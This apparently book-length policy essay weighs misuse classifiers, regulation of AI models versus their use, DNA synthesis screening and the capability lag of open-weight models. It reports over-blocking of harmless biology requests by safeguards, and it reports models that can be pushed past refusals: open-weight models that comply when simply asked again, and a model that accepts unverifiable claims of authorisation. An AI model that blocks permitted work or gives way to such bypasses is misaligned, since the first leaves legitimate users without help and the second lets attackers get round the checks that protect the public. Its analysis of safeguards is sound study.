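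Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value lost. A result above 1 means the measure does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it. Anderljung and Hazell published a journal version of the paper with Moritz von Knebel in 2025. It also concludes that restricting what people can do with AI makes sense in some cases where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted restriction exists.

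Suppose people send a model 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Even a filter that blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and only 0.5 percent of the harmless ones would block 950 dangerous requests and about 500,000 harmless ones, or about 526 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

If each wrong block costs a user $1, the total cost is about $183 million a year. If there is also a 0.02 percent chance each year that someone will use the model without the filter to cause $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year. If stopping 95 percent of dangerous requests removes 95 percent of that risk, the filter prevents $190 million in expected harm a year, slightly more than it costs.

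In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, $200 million spread over a year's 365,000 dangerous requests is $548 each. With each harmless request worth $1, the value ratio is about 0.0055. The targetedness ratio is 95 divided by 0.5, or 190, and the product of the two ratios is 1.04.

Suppose instead that the dangerous requests come from petty fraudsters, and one in a hundred leads to a $10,000 loss, so the average harm is $100 per request. The same filter then prevents about $35 million in losses a year but still costs $183 million. It would be worthwhile only if the average harm were above $526 per request.

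The cost also depends on what happens to a blocked user. When Fable 5 launched, users whose requests set off a classifier got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of a refusal. If that answer is worth 80 percent as much to a harmless user as Fable 5's would have been, each wrong block in the example costs 20 cents instead of $1.

| Danger | What a blocked user gets | Harm prevented per year | Cost of wrong blocks per year | Ratio |
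|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack | Nothing | $190 million | $183 million | 1.04 |
| 0.02% yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack | A weaker model's answer | $190 million | $37 million | 5.2 |
| Petty fraud | Nothing | $35 million | $183 million | 0.19 |
| Petty fraud | A weaker model's answer | Close to zero | $37 million | Close to zero |

Sending blocked users to a weaker model makes the filter a much more attractive defense against catastrophic attacks, provided the weaker model can't help with one. This approach doesn't prevent petty fraud, because an older model can write a scam message about as well as a new one.

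The example overstates the filter's protection in one respect, because an attacker who fails can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, he would have a better than even chance of succeeding within fourteen attempts. Closing his account after three blocked requests would cut his chance to about 14 percent, unless he could easily open another account. A filter is therefore much more useful with monitoring and identity checks than alone.

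Not every wrong block costs $1, either. A student who gets a worse explanation of cell division loses little, but a vaccine researcher might lose weeks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports user complaints about harmless requests triggering the safeguards and sessions stopping mid-task. Anthropic had expected such complaints, but argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary block, since programmers and lawyers could use the model in the meantime, but it would be a poor defence of a permanent one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of restricting whole fields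 of science, as Fable 5 nearly did at launch.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. If the filter in the example reduced its wrong blocks by the same proportion without letting through additional dangerous requests, its cost would fall to about $27 million a year. The filter would then be worth having even if the yearly risk were only 0.003 percent. Improving filters can therefore settle some disputes about whether a risk is large enough to act on, which is useful because nobody can measure the risk very well.

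Some filters are much less precise than the one in the example. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI classifier for AI-written text that caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. A misuse filter with those error rates would have a targetedness ratio of about 3 instead of 190. If it screened 100 million requests a day, it would wrongly block about 9 million of them, at a cost of $3.3 billion a year, and miss 740 of the 1,000 dangerous requests.

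Counting only the direct victims can make safeguards against ordinary misuse look worse than they are. Anderljung and Hazell mention an estimate that internet users would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. Few individual spam messages do much damage, but that many would make email nearly unusable. Restrictions do wider harm too. If academics lose access to frontier models, society becomes less able to find their flaws.

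### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. The text of a phishing email may be harmless in itself, saying only that a project has an urgent deadline and asking the reader to open a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself.

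They extend the argument to biological weapons. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. They conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. They still think developers should, morally speaking, bear some of the cost of harmful uses, because developers profit from the beneficial ones.

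In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thinks choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which they think models should refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used. They also listed non-consensual intimate images at first, but withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, since that restricts users far less than refusing all requests for emails would.

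That concession brings the two sides quite close. If a developer may block a whole category of requests when the category is harmful enough and few people need it, then model-level prevention can be justified even when the model lacks context. Missing context does lead to more wrong blocks, so the question is whether preventing the harm justifies them. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Account monitoring happens outside the model if "the model" means only its weights, so Narayanan and Kapoor can support it while denying that safety is a property of the model. But for a closed model, the developer usually does the monitoring.

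The objection seems weaker for requests that are specific to weapons than for phishing. Millions of people write persuasive emails every day, while very few have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. Missing one such request could also do far more harm than missing one phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor consider email scanners the best defence against phishing, but there is no equally good defence against a new disease.

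The objection still mostly holds for requests that both weapon makers and other scientists make. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom, and notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A filter will therefore either slow down medicine by blocking this work or help some attackers with the same steps by permitting it.

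Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024 that the information needed to make a pathogen was already on the internet, but this argument has become less convincing. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. The company has an interest in describing its product as powerful, but it also gave up business by blocking biologists, so its conclusion deserves some weight. Hong and colleagues' mid-2025 trial tested novices, so it can't settle what Fable 5 could do for a trained scientist.

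Hacking falls between phishing and weapons. Thieves and security staff may send identical requests, and a model can't check who is asking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. The best solution may be for the developer to check who the user is before the conversation starts, which would supply the missing context.

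### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in either field can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Both cost the same.

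When an unverified user asks Fable to write code that exploits a software flaw, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when the user asks for help with most kinds of biology research, Opus 5 does, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The release supports Narayanan and Kapoor in a literal sense, because the two versions have identical weights and differ in safety because of the safeguards around them. But the developer controls those safeguards, and no one else could have offered both versions.

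In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks alone can't prove that, since a laxer filter would also block fewer requests. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version missed.

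The less restricted version helps defenders find more software flaws. In a test on 1,829 flaws that were already public, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, a difference of about 150 flaws. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. For these customers, Anthropic limits what the model can be used for instead of vetting each one. This approach could work well where the useful task is narrow enough to build a product around, but tasks in biological research rarely are.

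Vetting has limits. *BioTIER* warns that users may share credentials or impersonate someone else, that some institutions supervise their scientists much better than others, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. Confirming that the chikungunya applicants were real scientists, for instance, would not have shown what they wanted the virus for. Vetting still greatly reduces the number of people a developer has to watch, and a user who has given a real name has more to fear from an investigation.

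Preventing misuse at the model also gives the developer considerable power over what other people can study. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card that it would detect requests about developing frontier language models and make the answers less effective without telling the user. Researchers were furious. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not drop it. Willison would have preferred that Anthropic drop it.

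Anderljung and Hazell point out that safeguards often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when nobody knows where they are. That is a good reason to keep the exact rules of a bioweapons filter secret, but not to hide the existence of a restriction that also affects the developer's competitors. An outside auditor could inspect the secret rules without publishing them. Attackers still wouldn't know the rules, and the developer would find it harder to pass off a commercial restriction as a safety measure.

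## The argument for preventing misuse at the user and the use

Some people don't want developers to have that kind of power, and think the law should deal with whoever misuses a model, not regulate the model itself. Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in light rules on developers. In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an essay with a similar title, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use".

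### Different policies under one name

People who want to "regulate use" don't all want the same thing. Perault mostly wants governments to enforce the laws they already have against fraud, civil-rights violations and the sharing of intimate images without consent. He would spend money on training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. In Hyperdimensional in 2024, Dean Ball gave this approach a clearer name, "conduct-level regulation". The law forbids a harmful act whatever tool is used, and governments enforce it mainly after someone has committed or attempted the act.

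Others want rules for particular uses before anyone is hurt. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed regulating AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure (quoted in Willison, 2024). An essay in Tech Policy Press offers the American health-privacy law, HIPAA, as a model. Congress passed it long before hospitals used much AI, but it still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

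Rescorla thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because they can turn to open-weight ones, and concludes that society has to manage the effects instead. In practice that means patching software, checking orders for dangerous materials and preparing hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view and would put most defences where attackers use a model's output.

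These policies would differ greatly in their effect on a bioterrorist. The threat of prison under criminal law may not deter him. Rules on AI in healthcare don't apply to him, because he isn't providing healthcare. But a DNA supplier may stop him by refusing his order, even if he doesn't fear prison.

### Hammers, start-ups and copies

Perault argues that the wrong is the harmful act, not the tool used to commit it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. Legislators also didn't regulate the basic protocols behind email and websites, although criminals use both. Howard compares the developer of a model to the developer of a web browser or word processor, who can't ensure that nobody uses the product for harm.

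American law does regulate some tools, however. Congress has banned civilians from buying newly made machine guns since 1986, although murder was already illegal. Legislators seem to tolerate a dangerous tool when it has many good uses and one person can do only limited harm with it, which is true of a hammer but not of a machine gun. A frontier model has far more good uses than either, but people disagree about how much harm one person could do with it, so the hammer analogy can't settle whether to regulate the model itself.

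A second premise is that rules on models burden harmless users and small developers. Perault writes that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, and start-ups can't. If complying costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend 20 percent. Some start-ups would give up, and customers would have fewer models to choose from.

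This is a good objection to rules that cover every developer. It is much weaker against SB 53, which California enacted eight months after Perault's essay, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to large companies. The law may still hurt a start-up that builds on another company's model, if that model starts refusing harmless requests from the start-up's customers. Andreessen Horowitz's interest is a reason to check its claims about cost, but large developers may have the opposite interest, since expensive rules can keep out their rivals.

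Defenders of the use-based view also point out that software is easy to copy. A law against fraud applies to everyone who runs a copy of a published model, while a rule on the developer doesn't. This is a strong argument about models that are already public, but it gives little reason to oppose rules for a model that is still on its developer's computers.

### Publishing a model as speech

Publishing weights may count as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects against most government restrictions. The nearest precedents concern ordinary software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech, but withdrew the opinion when it decided to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. In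 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in 2001 but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

A court might treat model weights more like a machine than an essay, because nobody can read billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. Programmers, by contrast, write and read source code. No court appears to have decided how to treat weights.

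The First Amendment doesn't protect everyone who publishes instructions for a crime. In 1997 an appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession an AI developer would not make.

Even if publishing weights is protected speech, most rules on models would survive. A duty to test a model, guard its weights or check customers' identities doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Duties to disclose information are more vulnerable. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, and a developer might object to publishing its SB 53 framework on similar grounds. But courts can also block rules on use on free-speech grounds. That same year, a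 federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, which regulated a use of AI rather than the models themselves.

### When rules on use reach further than rules on models

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on models do. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. At least a dozen other states had very similar bills. HB 1709 was meant to prevent discrimination, and it would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and insurance.

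The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it covered minor preliminary choices. A firm might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to ask a chatbot to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that merely used AI. A larger employer would still have had the same trouble. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that such paperwork would deter some companies from using AI and lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers, even though the economic benefits of a new technology tend to come from many people experimenting with it.

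HB 1709 is good evidence against broad rules on use, but not against all rules on use. The EU's ban on nudification apps, for example, covers a single use and does not affect most businesses. HB 1709 was also aimed at lawful companies that treat people unfairly, and scammers would not have filed the impact assessments it required. Texas dropped it and in June 2025 enacted HB 149, a much narrower law that is closer to conduct-level regulation. For private companies, HB 149 mostly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of causing particular harms, such as inciting violence or suicide.

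Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that legislators can't foresee how people will use a general-purpose model, especially if AI makes new kinds of science and commerce possible. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, similarly told Canadian parliamentarians that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself, and that regulating it one use at a time is a losing game of "whac-a-mole", according to openparliament.ca.

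But people who test models can't foresee everything either. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting, since some of the tools won't exist yet, and proposes continuously evaluating systems in real use instead. Rules for particular uses and tests of models therefore share this problem. Laws against harmful conduct largely avoid it, because a murder statute, for example, applies whatever weapon is used.

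### Watching the users

Enforcing a rule about use requires knowing what people are doing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Ball quotes, predicted that such rules would end in "universal surveillance". He argued that a rule on the technology leaves everyone else free because the company that makes it can comply alone. Ball answered that Mowshowitz had confused rules on use with rules on conduct, such as the law against fraud, which police enforce without watching everybody's email.

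Ball seems right about fraud, because its victims usually find out and can complain. Somebody planning to release a pathogen has no victim yet. To catch him before he acts, police need an informant, a suspicious purchase or access to his conversations. If they rely on conversations with chatbots, some company or agency has to scan a great many innocent ones. If he runs a model on his own computer, they need access to the computer. So a policy that relied on punishing conduct might need little surveillance for ordinary misuse and a great deal for catastrophic misuse.

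Mowshowitz's alternative also involves surveillance. Anthropic already stores the traffic on its most capable models, and requiring developers to prevent misuse would encourage others to do the same. Many people would still prefer this to monitoring by the state, because a company can close an account but can't imprison anyone. Checking purchases of dangerous materials intrudes less than either, since the supplier sees only what a customer orders.

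### Defences that work whichever model the attacker used

A patched computer resists an attack regardless of who wrote the malicious code. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself, used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had computers without the fix. AI can find flaws for defenders as well as attackers, but these hospitals needed to install a fix that already existed. Rescorla thinks the present situation favours attackers and may do so for some time.

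For disease, the equivalent is to notice an outbreak early and have the means to fight it. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Suppose an engineered virus infects 100 people at first and the number doubles every four days. If doctors recognise the new disease on day 40, there are already about 102,000 cases. If sewage monitoring finds the virus on day 24, there are 6,400, a sixteenth as many.

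An early warning is of little use without supplies. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out airborne particles, but officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year. Medicines help if they already exist. After the anthrax letters of 2001, about 32,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, and 22 became infected. But anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and doctors might have no drug for a new virus.

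The great advantage of these defences over model safeguards is that they also work against natural epidemics and against criminals who don't use AI. Even someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is very unlikely has good reason to stockpile masks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for this reason, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

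### Who has to screen orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Before making it, the supplier can compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. These checks interest people who worry about AI because a sequence can't infect anyone until someone makes it, whether a person or an AI designed it.

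DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily for years. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) mention in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that hadn't vetted the order properly. By 2024, major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that a DNA company like his would ask for regulation because screening costs money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

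The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. They have an interest too, since the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. That is less of a reason for suspicion, though, when the suppliers themselves want the rule.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that replaces the 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence), report suspicious orders and keep records for at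 least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. So the federal government now wants a general-purpose tool to have a built-in safeguard against misuse.

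The largest gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal study, cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funds. Suppliers that also serve federal grantees may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Private buyers are still partly regulated, as *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out, because older laws forbid suppliers to sell certain toxin genes and export-controlled sequences to unauthorised people.

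王 quotes experts who see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different companies and join them together. Gronvall notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen's DNA without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

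California has closed part of the funding gap. Its AB 1864, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to any supplier that makes synthetic DNA in the state or sells it to a customer there, whoever is paying. The Assembly approved the final version 77 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). A supplier that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 a day, but only the attorney general can sue. The law is tied to the 2024 federal framework, so the new federal standards won't apply under it unless legislators amend it.

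| Rule | Who must screen | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Exempts private buyers |
| California AB 1864 | Suppliers that produce or sell in the state | Signed September 2026 | Covers one state and uses the 2024 framework |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | Suppliers generally | Pending in Congress | Not yet law |
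| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 | Leaves enforcement to member states |
| UK guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published October 2024 | No penalties |
| China | Nobody under national rules, though some large suppliers screen | No national guidance | Has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers |

S. 3741 would also help with Esvelt's problem. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) says that suppliers would have to support ways of detecting orders split between companies, and that a company could face a penalty of up to $750,000. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases, which gives foreign suppliers some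 reason to comply with American rules. They also warn that screening rules could favour large suppliers over small ones. Perault makes the same objection to rules on AI models.

Even if most suppliers screen their orders, an attacker has some chance of getting dangerous DNA. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 percent screen, and 90 percent of those recognise a particular order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 28 percent chance of getting his DNA (the 20 percent that don't screen, plus a tenth of the 80 percent that do). If he could try three suppliers without consequences, his chance would rise to 63 percent. If the first refusal led the FBI to him, it would stay at 28 percent, so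 reporting suspicious orders matters as well as refusing them. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could go to one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want rules that keep this information hard to find.

AI may make dangerous orders harder to recognise. In October 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that some proteins redesigned by AI could slip past the screening software, the Hindustan Times reports. They didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful, and the software companies supplied fixes before the study came out. Screening software will probably need regular fixes, as antivirus software does.

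### Whether the argument holds for mass harm

For ordinary misuse, the use-based case is strong, because victims can complain, courts can order payment, and a scammer refused by one model can use another. Perault's essay relies on harms of this kind and doesn't discuss an attack that could kill thousands. But Perault accepts new laws if they address a risk supported by evidence and their benefits outweigh their costs. A narrow rule on frontier models might meet that condition, depending on how one judges the evidence.

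Conduct-level law alone works poorly against catastrophic misuse, because the threat of punishment comes too late for some attackers and doesn't deter others. Enforcement also requires police to identify the attacker. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that the United States is still not fully ready to determine responsibility for a biological attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Ball, who made the clearest case for conduct-level law in 2024, argued a year later that frontier models need something more.

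Defenders of the use-based view can answer that physical checks do what punishment can't, and do it more precisely than a chatbot. A developer learns almost nothing from a question about growing cells, but a supplier learns a lot from an order for part of the smallpox genome by a customer with no laboratory. This is probably their best argument, but it covers only some attacks. Neither Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin, nor the anthrax mailer needed synthetic DNA. Hackers order no materials, so the downstream defence against them is to repair millions of computers that belong to thousands of organisations. The fastest recent help with those repairs came from a developer, when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and gave it to defenders first.

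Rescorla would reply that safeguards on models fail against sophisticated attackers anyway. That may well be true of a state intelligence service, but a safeguard that stops only less sophisticated attackers still prevents some attacks, at least until those attackers can get an equally capable model without safeguards.

Support for DNA screening is also hard to reconcile with the principle that law should punish the act rather than restrict the tool. A DNA supplier hasn't done anything wrong when a stranger places an order, and a benchtop synthesizer is a tool with many legitimate uses. Anyone who would require DNA suppliers and synthesizer makers to guard against bioterrorists can't reject a similar duty for AI developers on principle. They have to argue that the duty would be too burdensome or achieve too little.

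How much a model's safeguards would achieve depends partly on the other defences. Suppose they stop half of all would-be attackers before they order anything. If DNA screening would let 28 percent of attackers through, the safeguards cut the share who get their DNA from 28 to 14 percent. If screening would let only 1 percent through, the safeguards cut that share by half a percentage point, and blocking vaccine researchers becomes much harder to justify. Nobody has measured the share that screening would actually let through. But the federal screening policy won't be in full force until October 2027, and in most American states a buyer with private money can still legally use a supplier that doesn't follow it.

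## Models with downloadable weights and the spread of dangerous capabilities

An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can download an open-weight model instead. The developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, so if it discovers a danger after release, it can do little except warn people.

Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but often they don't need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

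The largest downloadable models need so much hardware that most criminals would have to rent it, and the company renting it out could watch for misuse. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* mentions a recommended setup with at least 64 specialised chips. But smaller models follow quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model needs 160 gigabytes and fits on one good server.

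### How far behind the open models are

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the overall lag between open-weight and closed models by comparing the release date of an open-weight model with that of an earlier, publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed version of a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, gives his results. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and had its weights published 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

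The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from hacking tests into one score. In October 2026, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights after that, so the figure may have changed.

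The lag also depends on the kind of test. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on 70 short hacking tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that in the same simulation Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Yet K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, only about three months after the first closed model did.

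An attacker may care more about succeeding once than about the average success rate. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast models are improving. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of six and a half months means that leading closed models can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as open-weight models can. At the earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.8 times as long. Nobody seems to have measured the lag in biology as carefully, although SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed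 models on its biology tasks too.

### Using the lag to prepare

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and strengthening safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that the danger is real but thinks this approach will fail as a long-term policy.

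Toner argues that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, so a government that wants to track the most advanced models has few companies to watch. But reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Once a model can help a novice attack a power grid, more and more people can afford to build or run one like it, and a government that wants to stop them all has to watch a growing number of people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion.

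She would treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She supports modest delays to lengthen it, and tests that give earlier warning, because defenders can start work once they can clearly foresee a capability. But if several dangers arrive within a few years, or the defences prove very hard to build, she thinks society may not avoid catastrophic attacks even with these measures.

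The first part of the defenders' work, fixing security bugs, has gone fast. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 of them in Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Getting the fixes to users is harder. Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model reverse-engineered the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it protects users. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also considers deployment the remaining hard part.

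Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and each month the owners of half the remaining ones install the fix. After three months 125,000 computers are vulnerable, and after seven months about 7,800. A lag of seven months instead of three therefore gives owners time to fix about 117,000 more computers. But if another 20,000 machines run old hospital equipment that nobody can update, those remain vulnerable however long the lag is, and an attacker will look for them.

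The table gives rough judgements about what defenders could do in the time available.

| Defence | Within three months | Within seven months | Probably not in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular software | Fix many serious flaws and send out automatic updates | Search again with better models | Reach every neglected copy |
| Hospitals and utilities | Find exposed systems and disconnect some | Update most ordinary computers and rehearse working without them | Replace old equipment |
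| DNA screening | Update the software of willing suppliers | Sign up more suppliers | Bind every supplier by law |
| Outbreak response | Buy masks and medicines already on sale | Extend sewage monitoring | Build factories or develop a new type of vaccine |

The outlook is worse for biology. The new federal policy on DNA screening takes eleven months to come fully into force. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation. Toner would answer that the time to prepare for biological risks began earlier, since she already thought when she wrote that models able to help novices make known pathogens were clearly foreseeable. That is a good reason to have started then, but it is little help to a country that didn't.

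Even in software, defenders are struggling to keep up. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of critical flaws that became public in October 2026, known as "Black October". Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, cites reports that emergency responders were strained and reads this as a sign that the system was working. That may be true, but a strained system has less capacity to handle the next release.

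### What open release is good for

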